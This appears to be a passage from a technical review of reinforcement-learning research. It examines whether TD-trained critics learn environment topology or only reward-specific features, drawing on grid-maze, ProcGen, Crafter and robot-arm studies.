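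In the other setting, networks are trained specifically to learn the eigenvectors, as in the work of Wu and colleagues. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* scores such networks by principal angles. A good score means that the training objective works, but it is not evidence about a critic trained with a different objective.

Successor-feature agents are an intermediate case. They learn by TD to predict the discounted sum of their own future features, so they have many cumulants, and the theory is more favourable to them than to a single-reward critic. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* obtains spectral directions from such a network. The agent moves at random, the network's output for each visited state becomes one row of a matrix, and the matrix's right eigenvectors give the directions. An untrained network's outputs would also yield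 directions, so showing that the trained network's directions are slow modes of the environment still requires comparing them with eigenvectors computed from P.

### Reward-trained critics in grid mazes

*Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (Fang and Stachenfeld, 2023) provides the closest look at an ordinary critic in a small grid. The agent had to find a hidden reward in an open 8-by-8 arena, seeing only an image of its own position. An encoder compressed the image into ten units, and a small network computed action values from them. The whole critic learned by one-step TD with a maximum over actions, using data from random moves.

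When the agent learned from reward alone, the encoder tended to expand the part of its space that held the states near the reward. A second version was also trained to predict its next encoded state, and its features resembled the arena's overall layout more closely. The reward-only encoder had more units that were inactive in every state and separated randomly chosen states less.

A critic that mainly represents its value function would spread out the states near the reward along V and bunch the distant ones together, because under a good policy value falls off geometrically with distance from the goal. At γ = 0.9, neighbouring states next to the goal differ by 10% of the goal's value, but seven steps further out they differ by less than 5%.

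The evidence is thin, however: three-dimensional plots from two runs, judged by eye, of ten units that come one hidden layer before the features Φ of the theorems. A numerical test would have been easy. Under a random walk, the arena has two equally slow modes, left–right and up–down, and ten random features would contain about 16% of them, so Fang and Stachenfeld could have compared the ten units with that baseline. They also moved the goal and retrained only the value network, but they reported this test only for versions with the prediction task.

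Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) also moved the goal for reward-only critics in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their DQN agents learned by one-step TD to reach one goal in a 15-by-15 maze, again from images. The researchers then froze the image encoder's 32 output features and trained a new value network on them for each of the maze's 173 possible goals.

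With ordinary ReLU units, many sets of features were very useful for goals similar to the original one, where similarity was based on the SR. For dissimilar goals, they did much worse than learning from scratch and nearly as badly as having no encoder. Averaged over all the goals, ReLU features learned from reward alone did worse than learning from scratch. When the experimenters replaced the new value network with a linear head, none of the frozen features beat learning from scratch.

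This is nearly the reward-swap experiment that would best separate topology features from reward-specific ones, and so far it is the strongest evidence for the reward-specific kind. Features that spanned the maze's slow modes should have given a linear head a reasonable start on most goals. Two other results in the same study weaken the inference:

- ReLU critics that also predicted successor features, which theory expects to favour topology, were among the worst at transfer. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a map is missing.
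- Critics with a different activation function, FTA, transferred to similar and dissimilar goals alike, even with no extra task. FTA turns each number into a sparse code of 20 numbers. This change had a larger effect than any extra prediction task.

Each new goal also requires a new policy, so P changed along with the reward. The experimenters saved the features as soon as the agent could reliably reach the goal, possibly before the features had settled.

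The same study scored features for "dynamics awareness". *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022) defines this as giving similar features to states that are adjacent in time and dissimilar ones to states further apart. We can compute a version of this score for the corridor by dividing the average squared change over one step by the average squared difference between random pairs of states, then subtracting the result from 1. Any non-constant eigenvector then scores exactly its eigenvalue. The slow mode scores 0.71, but the state's number scores 0.70 and the value function for a reward in state 4 scores 0.65. A high score could therefore come from a map, from smooth inputs or from a critic that has learned only V.

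In Wang, Miahi and colleagues' maze, the features that transferred best had medium to high dynamics awareness. In the 2022 comparison of agents that learn from images, most training methods had similar scores on this measure, so it may not distinguish critics well in practice.

### Critics with a network of their own

Many actor-critic agents use one network for both the policy (the actor) and the value predictions (the critic). In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave each its own network and measured how the features changed. They trained agents on the 16 ProcGen games with three actor-critic methods, PPO and two related ones. All three methods trained the critic on mixtures of short and long returns, so none used pure one-step TD.

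The measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO, features in the separate networks differed from those in a shared network as follows:

| Information that the features give about | Critic | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Which features come next | +324% | −96% |
| The value of the state | +41% | +37% |
| Which game level the agent is in | +35% | −20% |
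| Which action led from one step to the next | −48% | +23% |

The 324% shows that the critic's features at one step predict those at the next much better than a shared network's do, which suggests that critics learn about transitions. However, predictable features need not be slow. A pattern that flips its sign at every step has the lowest possible eigenvalue, −1, but its current value determines the next one exactly.

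Predictable features can also depend on the reward. In Garcin and colleagues' example of an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line, the most compact features that still allow perfect value predictions consist only of one code for each possible value. Even these features carry a lot of information about their successors, because the Bellman equation ties each value to the next. A critic that had learned only V would therefore show the same kind of increase.

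The 35% increase in information about levels is just as ambiguous. The transition eigenvectors could explain it. The level never changes during an episode, so levels behave almost like disconnected regions, and in a game with 200 training levels the top 200 eigenvectors would mostly identify levels. But the value function also differs between levels, and Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to that.

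The loss of information about actions is slight evidence that the features don't form a detailed map of the agent's position, since a detailed map would often show which way the agent moved from one position to the next. The features could still form a coarse map, because a map made only of the slowest patterns would blur single steps.

Some of the change may also come from the data, because separating the networks altered how the agent played, and the images it then saw contained more information about value. The study shows that critics specialise in value and in how states follow one another. This is relevant to both reward and topology, but mutual information cannot separate their effects.

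### Editing the state and recording the prediction

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested a critic through its outputs instead of its features. They trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft where the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also gains 0.1 when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls.

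After 10 billion training steps, they froze the critic and recorded 10,000 new episodes. They then changed only one or two things in states from those episodes and checked whether the predicted values followed the order that the game's rules imply.

| Edit | Expected result | Share of cases that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Swap inventories between an early and a late state | Late inventory lowers the value of both | 89.1% |
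| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe, or both | Value is highest with both present | 95.6% |
| Remove the iron ore, the stone pickaxe, or both | Value is highest with both present | 87.7% |
| Make a ripe plant unripe | Value falls | 99.3% |
| Remove visible water | Loss is largest when health and water are low | 82.3% |
| Remove visible cows | Loss is largest when health and food are low | 83.2% |

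If the order were random, the critic would pass the plant test half the time and the diamond, iron, water and cow tests at most about a quarter of the time. In the diamond test, the critic's prediction depends on whether the agent has the tool it needs to collect a diamond, so the result reflects more than an association between diamonds and reward.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. In one sense it must, because the value of a diamond depends on the rules for mining it. But every test in the table concerns a rule that affects future reward, so a critic that represented only the exact value function would be expected to pass them all. To find topology features, one would need an edit that changes where the agent can go without changing how much reward it can expect. The correct prediction would then stay the same, so one would have to look for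 a change in the features.

The diamond, iron and plant tests also use states from just before the agent collected the item. They show what the critic has learned about an item within reach, whereas slow modes describe how distant parts of the environment connect.

The inventory belongs to both categories. The critic uses it to estimate how much reward is left, because the agent has no memory and each achievement is rewarded only once. The inventory also changes slowly compared with the agent's position, and many of its changes are hard to undo, so a slow mode of Crafter's transitions could well separate states with few tools from states with many, whatever the reward. The output tests cannot show whether the critic would still represent the inventory if achievements gave no reward.

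Reward also affected the agent's P. In 69% of the recorded episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas slowly losing health would have brought negative rewards. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this behaviour. The two agents' transition matrices would presumably have different eigenvectors, even though the rules of the game are the same.

The critic learned from λ-returns with a weight of 0.8 (the κ of the earlier formula) and γ = 0.99. In the tabular equations, these settings make the constant part of the error decay about 21 times as slowly as a pattern with eigenvalue 0, compared with 100 times under one-step TD. Slow patterns therefore still last longer in the error, but by a smaller margin. All the tests used one critic from a single training run.

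### When reward and layout look alike

In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object, with one network shared by the actor and the critic. The critic learned from Monte Carlo returns, without bootstrapping. They recorded the 64 activations that feed both heads during three successful attempts, reduced them to three dimensions by PCA, and coloured each point by its reward.

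In the trained networks, states with similar rewards lay close together. This does not establish that the features are specific to reward, because the reward in this task rises as the gripper gets closer to the object. Features that encoded only the gripper's position would produce a similar pattern.

The untrained networks are more informative. Some agents received raw images, while others received compressed codes from a separate network trained to reconstruct images of the scene without any reward. An untrained policy network that received the codes arranged states by reward about as well as the trained ones did, and this held for four methods of random weight initialization. An untrained network that received raw images showed no such order. For the agents with compressed codes, the structure was therefore already in the input, but someone who looked only at plots of the trained network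 would have attributed it to reinforcement learning.

A feature that reflects the environment's transitions can also be mistaken for one that reflects reward. Lintunen and Machado examined which parts of the screen affect the Laplacian features that their agent learned in Montezuma's Revenge. The network that produces these features never uses the game's reward, yet the features were sensitive to keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display. Lintunen and Machado's explanation is that these things change when the agent gains access to a new region. A critic's unit that responds to keys may therefore reflect which rooms the agent can now enter, rather than anything specific to reward.
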